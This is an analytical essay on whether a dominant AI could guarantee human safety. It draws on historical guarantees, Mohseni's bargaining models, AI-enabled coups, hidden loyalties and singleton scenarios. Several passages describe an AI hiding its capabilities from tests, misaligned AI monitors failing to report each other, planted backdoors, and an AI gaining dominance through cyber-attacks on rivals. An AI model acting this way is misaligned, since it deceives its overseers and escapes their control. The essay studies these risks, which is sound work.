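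Humans may one day face the same exchange, and Mohseni shows why its timing matters. Suppose people get 10 from their present arrangement with AI and can still halt the development of stronger systems. Continuing could give them 12 and also benefit the AI, but once the AI is stronger, it will concede only 6. People who foresee this will halt development, and both sides will lose the possible gains. A binding promise of 12 would solve the problem, but it has to bind an AI that may later outthink whoever enforces it. If people wait to negotiate the promise, the AI will already have more bargaining power. Mohseni therefore wants the commitments in place while humans can still halt development.

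The United States had not promised to defend Kuwait. The two countries had no defence treaty, and the State Department said so publicly in July 1990, while Iraqi troops were gathering at the border. Iraq invaded on 2 August and controlled the country within about two days. The United States turned out to have a strong motive to intervene, partly because of oil and partly because it did not want to let an annexation stand. In November the Security Council authorised force. A coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991 and had driven the Iraqi army out by the end of February. Retreating Iraqi troops set more than 600 oil wells on fire, and some 600 people were still missing after the war.

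In October 1994 Iraq moved Republican Guard divisions towards Kuwait again. The United States rushed in troops within days, and the Iraqis pulled back. American strength and interest in the Gulf had not changed much in four years. But by then the United States had a defence agreement with Kuwait, had equipment stored nearby and had already fought one war over the country, so Saddam Hussein no longer had to guess whether it would defend Kuwait.

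### Prevention and restoration

In 1991 the guarantor restored Kuwait after Iraq had invaded, and in 1994 it prevented a second invasion. Both outcomes count as success for a state, but for humans facing a much stronger AI, perhaps only prevention would.

Restoration is possible only if some victims survive, someone can still beat the attacker, and the guarantor comes through the conflict strong enough to do it. Grey made the last point in 1914, against those who wanted Britain to stay out of the war and "put things right" at the end. He doubted that any great power, whether it fought or not, would by then be able to exert its superior strength. Restoration is impossible after extinction or under an AI that nobody can remove.

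The prospect of restoration can deter an attacker that wants territory or a population to tax, by convincing it that it won't keep what it takes. It doesn't deter an attacker that gets what it wants from the destruction itself, or one that kills people as a side effect of clearing land for something else.

Restoration can also fail by returning territory or property without independence. Before the invasion, Germany sounded Britain out about a promise to preserve Belgium's "integrity" after the war. Grey refused. He told the Commons that integrity was the least part of what Britain cared about, and that if Germany marched through unopposed, Belgium might keep all its territory and still lose its independence. An AI that conquered people and later returned only their houses and savings would fall short in the same way, because human standing includes self-government.

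Prevention is a much harder standard to meet, because a single failure breaks it. The guarantee of Belgium lasted 75 years, which is a good record for a treaty. But a guarantee with a 99 percent chance of holding in any given year has only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century (0.99^100). At 99.9 percent a year, the chance is 90 percent. Belgium recovered after its guarantee failed, though it suffered terribly, but humans could not recover from a permanent loss of standing.

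A guarantor that only restores human standing after an attack can stay far away until then, but one that prevents attacks has to be there beforehand, watching the systems that might attack and able to stop them at short notice. A guarantor that can do this already holds much of the power it would need to mistreat the people it protects.

### When the guarantor makes demands

Guarantors usually ask for something in return. The powers that guaranteed Belgium required it to stay neutral, and its envoy accepted their terms in 1831 as "hard and onerous conditions". A guarantor's demands can even extend to an ally's territory. The United States and Denmark have been allies in NATO since 1949, and a 1951 agreement lets American forces use bases in Greenland, a self-governing territory of about 57,000 people within the Danish kingdom. In January 2025, shortly before he returned to the presidency,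 Donald Trump declined to rule out military or economic force to acquire the island. A year later he threatened to impose tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that would last until the United States had a deal to buy it.

On 21 January 2026 Trump said he would not use force, and after meeting NATO's secretary-general he withdrew the tariff threat and announced the framework of a future deal. Danish and Greenlandic leaders still insisted that sovereignty was not negotiable, and further talks followed.

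The United States was as able to defend Denmark in those months as it had ever been, but that strength left Denmark with no stronger protector to appeal to, and American troops were already in Greenland. European governments objected together and financial markets fell, which may have influenced Trump more than the alliance treaty did. If so, the United States held back because of parties it still needed. An AI guarantor might similarly demand land, energy or a say in elections, and the people it protected would have little to bargain with if it needed nobody.

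In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry gave an influential explanation of why a dominant power would bind itself. A state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, walk away, or build institutions that limit its own freedom along with everyone else's. He calls the last option strategic restraint. The leading state gives up some of what it could take now. In return, weaker states cooperate willingly, which takes fewer resources than forcing them, and the leading state gets rules that suit it and may outlast its dominance. Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, which helped create the United Nations, NATO and new economic institutions.

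Ikenberry's argument for restraint depends heavily on the leading state expecting to decline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that domination is worth 10 a year for the 20 years that a state stays on top and nothing afterwards, while restraint is worth 6 a year for 60 years because other states go on supporting the order. Domination then yields 200 in total, and restraint yields 360. But if the state could stay on top for all 60 years, domination would yield 600. The argument would therefore give no reason for restraint to an AI that expected never to lose its lead and needed no cooperation from humans.

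Even for states, the argument fits only part of the historical record. The United States restrained itself mostly towards allies it wanted to keep out of Soviet influence. In the same years it helped overthrow governments in Iran (1953) and Guatemala (1954). The Greenland dispute suggests that institutions restrain a leading state only while its leaders value what the institutions provide.

Ikenberry also thinks that democracies can bind themselves more credibly than other states, because outsiders can watch their debates and gain some influence over the result. But open debate can also expose a weak guarantee. In 1867, Prussians could follow what British ministers said in Parliament, and they learned how little the guarantee of Luxembourg meant. Openness is useful to the weak in either case, because it helps them judge whether a guarantor deserves their trust.

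With AI, humans might not get even that much. Mohseni considers people who would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. If the AI would gain 100 by continuing and a test has a 90 percent chance of exposing any pretence, hiding its ability gains it 10 on average, so it hides whenever the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than 10. In his model, a well-meaning AI hides just as a hostile one does, provided it values continuing and highly capable systems are not too common. People would then learn very little from testing about the AI's strength or motives, both of which they need to know to judge a guarantor.

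### Who guards the guarantor?

If an enforcer makes a powerful AI respect humans, something has to make the enforcer do it. Mohseni raises this objection to the hope that law could protect humans who have lost their leverage. If another AI enforces the law, the protection depends on that AI's concern for humans. If the constraint is built into the powerful AI itself, it is a form of alignment. He concludes that "binding institutions move the alignment question to the enforcer". If AI stays an obedient tool, the question moves to the goals of whoever commands it.

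Adding a second enforcer to watch the first raises the question of who watches the second. In his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz argued that this chain need not go on forever, because guardians can check one another. If A watches B, B watches C and C watches A, everyone is watched. This works only if each guardian does better by punishing another's breach of the rules than by ignoring it. Guardians who deal with one another repeatedly can create that incentive, for instance by also punishing anyone who ignores a breach.

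Guardians who check each other protect humans only if they have agreed to punish harm to humans. They may instead watch each other closely to make sure that none takes more than its share, as Austria, Prussia and Russia did when they partitioned Poland.

Mohseni's model shows how such checking could break down among AI systems. An aligned system leaves humans a share of resources, say 5 percent, and keeps the rest. A misaligned system leaves humans nothing, but monitors sometimes catch it and take away a fraction of what it has, say 20 percent. Mohseni assumes that a system spreads faster the more it keeps. Misaligned systems therefore spread faster than aligned ones if their expected loss is below 5 percent. In this example, that happens when monitors catch fewer than one in four misaligned systems.

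Now suppose the monitors are themselves AI systems and the misaligned ones never report anybody. If monitors would catch half of all offenders when every monitor is honest, they catch a quarter once half of them are misaligned. That is the tipping point. Below it the misaligned systems die out, and above it they take over. The general formula for the tipping point is

1 − x/(σq),

where x is the share that aligned systems leave to humans, σ the fraction that monitors take from an offender, and q the detection rate with honest monitors. With the numbers above it gives 1 − 0.05/(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.5. If q drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the tipping point drops to about 0.17, so a one-sixth minority of bad guardians would be enough to corrupt the rest.

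Mohseni advises drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. Human monitors meet this condition, and misaligned systems could not replace them one by one as they could replace AI monitors. But human monitors also have to catch offenders that are good at hiding. If they caught only one in five, a misaligned system would lose 4 percent on average, less than the 5 percent an aligned system gives up, so misaligned systems would spread no matter how honest the monitors were.

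## What concentrated power costs, and why protection may need it

A guarantor strong enough to prevent attacks on people brings power concentration, in which a few hold decisive force or control and the rest cannot resist or remove them. This has four separate disadvantages, some of which would remain even if the guarantor had excellent intentions.

### Four costs

One harm of concentrated power is domination, which means being subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere, even if they never use it. Philosophers usually explain it with the example of a kindly slave master. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the law lets the master treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, but he mostly leaves them alone. If freedom only means that nobody interferes with you, these slaves are fairly free, which many people find hard to accept. The philosopher Philip Pettit has revived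 an older, Roman idea of freedom, which he described to Persuasion as not having a boss. According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the Romans considered a slave wholly unfree no matter how much latitude the master gave.

An AI guarantor could be in the master's position. Suppose it stops every attack on humans and never gives anyone an order, but could cancel an election whenever it liked. People would probably start to avoid whatever they thought might annoy it, so its power would affect their lives even if it never cancelled an election.

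Pettit notes that Niko Kolodny challenged the role this idea of freedom plays in republican thinking about what the law and the state should do. A common objection is that it makes freedom impossible, because enough of your neighbours could always gang up on you. But your neighbours would first have to agree among themselves, and the police would try to stop them, while the master needs nobody's agreement. If that difference is what matters, domination comes in degrees and gets worse as fewer people have to cooperate to interfere with you.

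The people who control a protector may also abuse it. On 23 August 1973, President Salvador Allende of Chile appointed Augusto Pinochet to command the army. Nineteen days later the armed forces overthrew Allende, and Pinochet ruled until 1990. If the forces are automated, the abuser could even be an outsider. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a cyber-attack can give the attacker control of a country's military power, while other kinds of attack only disable it.

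A protector that everyone relies on is a single point of failure, so it can also do great harm by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's software, which protects computers from attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Fewer than 1 percent of all Windows machines crashed. Most of the others escaped because they did not run CrowdStrike's software, but everyone would be exposed to a similar mistake by a sole guarantor.

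The remaining problem with concentrated power is lock-in, where people can no longer undo the arrangement they live under. The United States Constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment of that clause until then. The clause expired, and a ban took effect on 1 January 1808. If the drafters had been able to make an incorruptible AI enforce the clause forever, later generations could not have corrected the drafters' mistake.

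### If the guarantor is perfectly benevolent

If the guarantor wants what is best for people and always will, abuse is no longer a danger unless someone can steal or retrain it. The guarantor is still a single point of failure, because good intentions do not prevent errors. Lock-in becomes less likely, since a benevolent guarantor would want people to be able to correct its mistakes and their own. But people could end the arrangement only if the guarantor agreed that this was good for them, and its benevolence would not make its domination of them any less complete.

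People who hold that only welfare matters reply that domination by such a guarantor does no harm, because a power that is never used makes nobody's life worse. The kindly master's slaves have reason to fear that he will change his mind, or die and leave them to a cruel heir, but an AI that will never change or die removes those fears. Some people might still be unhappy about depending on it, but a welfarist can count that unhappiness like any other.

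This reply is serious, but it applies only to a guarantor that people know to be safe. A welfarist has good reason to worry about even a small yearly chance that the guarantor will turn on them, because it adds up over a century. A republican might accept a master if the alternative were extinction, and try to get rid of him later. The two views disagree mostly about cases in between, such as whether people should give up some self-government for longer and more comfortable lives. A welfarist values self-government only as far as it makes lives go better.

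### Why AI makes power easier to seize

Seizing a country has so far required the help of many people, some of whom may refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers hung back, legislators got inside and voted against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that they all go along is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. With 1,000 people it is about 0.004 percent. These figures exaggerate the protection that comes from needing many people, because a real plot can survive some refusals and people are more likely to obey when they see others obeying. But if the 1,000 helpers were copies of one AI model, they would probably all make the same decision, and this protection would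 mostly disappear.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three forms of this danger. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace soldiers and officials, and the leader would then no longer need anyone else's consent. A developer could also build in hidden loyalties, so that systems that appeared to serve the government or army that bought them would act for someone else in a coup. And a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, persuasion or cyber-attacks, which would give them an advantage over everyone else even without an automated army. The report's proposed remedies include training AI systems not to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the most capable ones.

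*AI Integrity* (2026) looks more closely at who could plant a hidden loyalty. It ranks sophisticated secret loyalties as harder to create than basic backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. It singles out company executives as a risk because they can often override security controls. They might be most tempted when their systems have suddenly become much more capable. The law may not deter them much, since apparently no American court has tested whether the main computer-crime statute covers employees who subvert a model using access they are allowed to have.

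One objection is that governments and rival companies will have AI too, so a plotter may face AI-assisted opponents as well as unprepared officials. This is a good reply to the worry about exclusive access, but a much weaker one to the worry about hidden loyalties, which could exist inside the opponents' own systems. Another objection is that plotters would have to trust an AI with enormous power while hiding the plot from people who might help them check the AI. If the AI were misaligned, it might keep the power for itself. That risk might make a careful plotter hesitate, but it also means a coup could help a misaligned AI take over.

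AI could even make coups harder. If developers trained a model to refuse illegal orders and the training worked, all 1,000 copies would refuse, including when a frightened soldier might obey. So whether AI weakens or strengthens the old protection depends heavily on what developers train it to do.

### Obedience and misuse

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that making AI obey better can reduce the risk that it takes power from humans to pursue goals of its own, but increase the risk that its controllers use it to take power from everyone else. The paper considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than humans at practically every intellectual task. Work that makes an AGI safer for its owners also makes it more useful to a bad owner, because it is hard to carry out a complicated plot with an AI you cannot control.

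A simple formula shows when better obedience is worth having. Let a be the chance that an AI obeys its controllers, t the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't, and m the chance that they use an obedient AI to cause one. The total risk is

(1 − a)t + am.

With t = 0.5 and m = 0.1, raising obedience, a, from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the total risk from 0.30 to 0.14, although the part from the controllers rises from 0.05 to 0.09. Now suppose 20 people can each command such an AI, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of misusing it. Then m, the chance that at least one of them does, is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64, and the same improvement in obedience raises the total risk from 0.57 to 0.63. These numbers are invented, but in general better obedience lowers the total risk only if the controllers are less dangerous than the disobedient AI would be.

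The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the problem follows from the meaning of alignment, since a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because it matters whose goals the AI shares. If it shares only one group's goals, nothing protects people outside that group, but nobody is left out if it shares the goals of everyone whose interests count morally. They also distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match its controllers' current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which the AI's goals continue to match when the controllers change their minds. Dynamic alignment makes an AI more useful for a long plot, but an AI with only static alignment can become misaligned over time.

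They think the tradeoff is likely in practice. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and the same method can teach a model to refuse harmful requests or to comply with them. A small amount of further training can undo a model's safety training. Anyone who can send a model messages can try to trick it into complying, but retraining it requires more access, and editing its internal representations requires access that normally only the developer has. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can do all three.

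Aligning an AI to values may not avoid the tradeoff, even though such an AI would refuse to help with a coup. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a superhuman AI with a stable goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed. But its designers might replace that goal before the AI became able to resist, or use the same techniques to build a second AI with worse goals. They might also never give it the goal, since customers want assistants that do as they are told. Many safety researchers want AI to accept correction from people, but those people could then also repurpose it.

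An AI aligned to a set of values would be much harder to misuse if it prevented anyone from changing them, but any mistakes in those values would then be locked in. Requiring many independent people to approve any change would partly solve this, because mistakes could still be corrected but no small group could take over the AI. This works only if technical controls enforce the rule against insiders, including the executives who could normally override those controls.

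Some measures could reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing the race between developers, giving outside assessors full access before release, and clarifying who is liable for harm. They see a reason to prioritize such measures over narrow technical ones. Publishing the weights of powerful models prevents a few companies from having sole control and helps independent safety researchers, but it also gives many more people the chance to misuse the models.

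### Who has leverage over AI

Controlling something that AI needs is another way to restrain it. But Mohseni shows in Proposition 8 that people have this leverage only if the AI cannot replace them with other suppliers. Suppose an AI would gain 10 from a year's supply of chips. If one group makes all the chips, it can bargain for part of that 10. If two identical groups can each supply everything the AI needs, they will undercut each other until neither gets more than it would have without a deal. This happens even if the AI could do nothing without chips.

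Suppliers can avoid this by acting jointly, but then the coalition holds the chokepoint and people outside it still have no leverage. Mohseni computed an example in which a small elite controls what the AI depends on. The elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI cares nothing for humans. If everyone else also has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict, they need a highly aligned AI much earlier to stay better off. Humans could then be better off on average even though most were worse off. Similarly, governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they depend little on taxes.

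Some proposals would govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. Such control could restrain a dangerous AI, but it would leave most people dependent on the goodwill of whoever had it, just as an obedient AI would leave them dependent on the goodwill of whoever it obeyed.

### The argument from cheap attacks

If concentrated power is this dangerous, the obvious alternative is to spread powerful AI widely. The main argument against doing so runs as follows:

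1. Some AI-enabled attacks are far cheaper than any defence against them.
2. So access to AI that enables those attacks must be restricted.
3. A restriction needs an enforcer stronger than anyone who tries to evade it.
4. So some concentration of power is unavoidable.

One commonly cited possible weapon for such an attack is mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Immune systems might fail to recognise it. Suppose each party able to make such a weapon has a 0.1 percent chance of using it in a given year. With ten such parties, the chance of an attack is about 1 percent a year, and with 1,000 it is 63 percent. A coup, by contrast, becomes less likely when more people have to agree to it. Restricting access reduces the number of people who can attack alone, but it can also reduce the number who have to agree to an abuse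 of power.

Critics of premise 1 point out that defence sometimes takes far fewer resources than attack. Adding one binary digit to an encryption key takes almost no effort and doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key. Making a biological weapon also requires equipment and laboratory skill as well as a design. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 in which access to a language model did not significantly improve people's plans for a biological attack, compared with using the internet alone. But they also cite evidence from AI companies in 2025 that newer models had become more useful for this. The balance differs between fields, so good encryption would not protect anyone from mirror life, and premise 1 is true if even one devastating attack takes few resources.

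Even if such attacks exist, other measures could reduce how much AI has to be restricted, though they probably would not remove the need in every case. Governments could control DNA orders and laboratory equipment, or developers could block dangerous uses of a model and leave the rest available to everyone. Controls on materials work best when an attack needs something rare. If an attack needs only common equipment, inspectors might have to watch every laboratory, which could require more surveillance than restricting AI. Deterrence has helped prevent nuclear war among a few states, but it would not stop attackers who hide their identity or don't mind dying.

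Premise 3 overstates how strong an enforcer has to be. If training a dangerous model requires advanced chips, whoever controls the chip supply can stop a rival that is stronger in every other way. But this control weakens as training gets cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, and with chip prices unchanged, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $410,000 to match five years later and about $1,700 after ten. An enforcer would have to watch many more people every year, or use its early lead to prevent others from ever building such models. Better defences might make the older models harmless by then, and the enforcer could stop watching for them.

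The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because concentrated force does not require concentrated control. A legislature of several hundred people can control an army that nobody in the country could fight. Similarly, several countries could share control of one AI enforcer, each with a veto over certain uses. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend distributing data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. Broad access conflicts with premise 2 if the available systems include the dangerous capabilities, but distributing the data centres and supply chain does not. Shared control also has weaknesses, since a veto can block action in an emergency, and an AI secretly loyal to one party could let that party act without the others.

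The argument gives good reason to restrict a few very dangerous capabilities, if they exist. But it doesn't show that one company, government or AI should hold all the power needed to restrict them, or that the restriction would do more good than harm. If a restriction removes a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe but creates a 2 percent yearly chance that the enforcer seizes permanent power, people may well be better off without the restriction.

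### Temporary and permanent guarantors

Perhaps the enforcer needs its power only for a while. A temporary guarantor would hold decisive force until people had built better defences or agreed on a treaty, and would then give it up. A permanent guarantor would never have to give up its power, so people would need to be confident that they could trust it forever.

Temporary powers have sometimes ended on schedule. The Roman republic appointed dictators for at most six months to deal with emergencies, and for centuries they generally gave the power back. But in 82 BC Sulla took the office without a time limit, although he later resigned. Caesar took it for life in 44 BC. Egypt declared a state of emergency after President Anwar Sadat was assassinated in 1981 and did not end it until 2012.

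The holder of emergency powers often decides whether the emergency is over, and has usually made enemies who may take revenge once it steps down. A guarantor against dangerous AI could always truthfully say that someone might still build one, and this claim would become more convincing as training became cheaper. Other people might also have stopped maintaining their own defences, so removing the guarantor would put them at risk.

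A guarantor that sincerely promises to step down can still break its promise if it keeps growing stronger, which is the commitment problem Mohseni describes. Suppose stepping down is worth 60 to the guarantor, keeping power is worth 100, and trying to keep power and failing is worth 0. If others have a 90 percent chance of removing it by force, trying to stay is worth 10 on average, so it steps down. If that chance has fallen to 10 percent by the agreed date, trying to stay is worth 90 on average, so it stays.

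A technological lead can grow even if the leader does nothing to widen it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers two groups on the same growth curve, one further along than the other. If both economies double every year and the leader is one year ahead, the leader always produces twice as much as the follower. But if growth keeps speeding up, that ratio rises. Suppose output is 100/n, where n is the number of years left until growth would in theory become infinite, and the leader is one year ahead. When the follower has ten years left, it produces 10 and the leader about 11. When it has two years left, it produces 50 and the leader 100. At 1.1 years, the figures are about 91 and 1,000. No economy could follow such a curve to the end, but following it for a while might give a leader enough of an advantage to buy up critical minerals or the best sites for power stations before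 others recognised their value.

A temporary guarantor is therefore most credible if other people keep control of something it needs until the handover is complete. For example, they might control its chip supply, or its authority might expire every few months unless several independent parties renew it. They have to arrange this before the guarantor is strong enough to refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that agreements to share power after AGI may be feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to speed up research dramatically.

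### Four questions for every candidate

Being strong enough to protect people tells us little about whether a guarantor would be safe to live under. Four further questions help with that:

1. Who holds the final force? In a dispute, the AI systems may obey someone other than the person with legal authority over them.
2. Who can remove them? A board may have the right to dismiss a chief executive, but this means little if the AI systems would help the executive stay.
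3. How many people must consent to an abuse? Only people who could independently refuse should count, so 1,000 copies of one model do not add 1,000 to the total.
4. Can people end the arrangement? They need to be able to do so without the guarantor's permission, and without leaving themselves defenceless.

In a working democracy, an elected government commands the army, and voters can remove that government. Many soldiers must cooperate to carry out an illegal order, and the legislature can change the army's powers or disband it. If a company's chief executive could secretly retrain a dominant AI, that one person would have ultimate control over the use of force. They could abuse it without anyone else's consent, nobody could remove them, and the arrangement could last as long as the AI did.

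## A single dominant aligned AI

A single dominant AI resembles the hegemon that may have kept small states safe after 1945 more closely than the other three candidates do. An AI stronger than all its rivals together would make the world a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-maker at the top, which can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes and the allocation of land. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine would all be singletons.

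A singleton need not interfere much in people's lives. Bostrom imagines a machine that people would hardly notice day to day, because it would only enforce a few background conditions, such as security. Many independent groups could pursue their own goals under it, as they do in a liberal democracy. So a dominant AI could in principle let people keep their property and elect their own governments. Whether it would do so depends mostly on what its makers aligned it to.

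### Three versions

An AI ruler is aligned to values and takes orders from nobody. If it values human self-government, it will stop a rival AI from attacking people and a general from seizing a country with AI. But if its makers left something important out of its values, nobody can force it to change them.

An obedient dominant AI does what one person or a small group tells it. It protects everyone else as long as its controllers want it to, and only they can correct its mistakes. An elected world government could also command such an AI, an arrangement close to Bostrom's democratic republic, but no such government exists.

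A guardian AI has the narrower job of stopping anyone from building an AI that could overpower it. It otherwise leaves people to run their own affairs, so it would not help them against a dictator who used only weaker AI.

The best-known proposal for a guardian is AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI nanny". *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a huge number of robots. Its designers would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, and people would use that time to work out how to build a superintelligence safely. A later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would hold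 off superintelligence forever.

Goertzel's argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can realistically halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with fewer resources and less intelligence.
3. Humans become less and less able to spot dangerous projects and stop them in time.
4. A nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would very probably bring about a good future by itself.
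5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

Besides guarding, his nanny would help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food and housing, which gives it many more chances to interfere with people. To restrain it, he proposes a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. This rule protects majorities, but it would not stop the nanny from moving 10 percent of people off their land if only those people objected.

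Premise 4 looks much weaker now than it did in 2011. Goertzel expected advanced AI to have explicit goals that its designers could write down. He conceded that turning an AI into a nanny might be harder if its designers had a relatively weak understanding of how it worked. Developers now train models instead of writing down goals for them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that training rewards an AI for doing what the trainer wants, but the AI's reasons for doing it remain largely unknown. Some critics think that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the same problems as building a safe superintelligence.

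A simpler guardian might use narrow AI that is good at surveillance and little else. It would be easier to build, but people would have to command it, and they would be running a global police force.

### How one system could become dominant

Whichever version its makers intend, one AI has to get ahead of the others and stay there. This could happen in four steps:

1. A lead: one developer builds an AI that can do AI research before anyone else has one.
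2. Faster self-improvement: that AI improves itself, or designs its successors, so quickly that the gap becomes large before rivals can start.
3. A decisive advantage: it turns its extra ability into enough power to defeat all its rivals.
4. Suppression: it uses that power to stop them from catching up.

Whether a lead is long enough depends on how fast the AI improves. Suppose the lead is L months and capability doubles every D months. When the closest rival reaches the point where the leader began, the leader has grown by a factor of

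2^(L/D).

With a three-month lead and a doubling time of one month, this is 2³, or 8. If doubling takes six months, it is only 2^0.5, or about 1.4. So one system can pull far ahead only if its capability doubles in much less time than its lead lasts. ("Capability" here could mean the amount of useful research the AI does in a month. Test scores don't translate easily into doublings.)

Whether the leader keeps its advantage depends on whether improvement gets harder. If the rival now improves at the same steady rate, the leader stays eight times as capable. But if the first doubling takes one month, the second two and the third three, the advantage shrinks. After three months, the leader has doubled its capability twice and is four times as capable as a rival that is just starting. After six months, the leader has doubled three times and the rival twice, so the leader is only twice as capable.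 If each doubling instead takes less time than the last, the ratio between them keeps growing.

A doubling time of one month would be hard to reach with current methods. If it takes three to six months to train a new model, a three-month lead allows one new generation at most. An AI might improve faster by rewriting the software around the model, or by learning as it works without full retraining. But more chips and power stations would take months or years to build. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already be starting a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change the economy.

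An AI that is eight times better at research still has to turn that ability into power. The quickest way is probably a cyber-attack on rival developers, which could delete their models or plant hard-to-find errors in their training. But the rivals would have their own AI, only a few months older, to help defend them. Buying up the world's chips or winning political influence would probably take longer than the lead lasts.

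Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts worry that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even by a superintelligence. Others expect espionage to make any technological advantage short-lived.

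The last step is awkward for an aligned AI, because it may have to break into other companies' computers or threaten their governments in order to protect people. Governments that saw this coming might attack first. Rendall and colleagues think China or the United States might risk nuclear war if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, though they find it hard to imagine either going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. Good security at rival companies would keep out a friendly AI as well as a hostile one.

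Dominance could also come more gradually. A larger AI has more resources to invest, so it may keep growing faster than the others until it dominates them. Large human organisations lose some of this advantage to internal quarrels, which copies of one AI might avoid. But the weaker systems could recognise the danger and unite against the leader.

People might also create a singleton by consent. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he thinks another catastrophe could build support for a stronger institution sooner. This route would avoid an attack on rivals, but people would have to agree on what the AI should do before they built it.

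### A record of short leads

So far, no model since GPT-4 has stayed ahead for long. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 lead changes up to June 2026. The median time at the top was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead since GPT-4, at 98 days.

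Seven weeks is too short to gain a large advantage unless improvement is extremely fast. The leader would grow about threefold with a doubling time of one month, and about 1.2-fold with six months. To gain a factor of eight, it would have to double about every 16 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes the shorter leads as a sign that competition has become much fiercer, with faster but smaller jumps from one leader to the next. This makes an early singleton less likely, because rivals have kept catching up before any leader could get far ahead.

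But a new leading model sometimes comes from the same developer as the last one. o1 replaced o1-mini, another OpenAI model, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI led for at least 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any improvement, however small, as a new lead, and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it ignored differences that might be due to chance.

Countries have had longer leads than models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If the United States merged the work of its best developers, the relevant lead might be seven months. That lead would amount to a factor of 128 with a doubling time of one month, but only about 2.2 with a doubling time of six months.

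The record can't rule out a later singleton, because both the lead and the doubling time could change. Epoch dates each lead from a model's release, so its data would miss a developer that kept a much better model private and used it for research. People still directed most AI research during these years. If AI took over that work and capability began to double every week, even a seven-week lead would mean a 128-fold advantage in capability.

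Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton would probably form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international organisations. He gave no date, so a few years of close competition is weak evidence against his forecast.

### What dominance could offer

A dominant AI could stop an attack without anyone's help or permission. The guarantee of Luxembourg lapsed when one of the guarantors invaded, but an AI with no equals would not depend on other guarantors' consent. It could also end the arms races that Bostrom fears between independent powers, and stop a race to settle space from using up resources that everyone might later need.

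A single dominant AI would also be free of competitive pressure that could erode good values. Suppose two AI systems start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and doubles its resources every year, while the other leaves some for humans and multiplies its resources by 1.95. After 20 years the selfish system is about 1.7 times as large as the generous one, and after a century it is nearly 13 times as large. If the two compete, the generous system has to become less generous or accept that it will eventually be weaker, whereas an AI without rivals could stay generous indefinitely.

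Thompson's model of theft and taxation gives a second reason to prefer an AI without rivals. An AI that is sure of keeping its territory can be patient, so it has less reason to take everything at once. But the people living under it would have no other AI to move to.

### One attempt at alignment

The main argument against a dominant AI is that its makers have to get it right before it becomes dominant, because any serious mistake could be permanent. As Bostrom puts it, "All the eggs are in one basket." Today, when a state adopts a ruinous policy, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and reformers can point to a country that does better. Nobody would have these remedies under a bad singleton. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately maintain different societies within it to reduce the danger.

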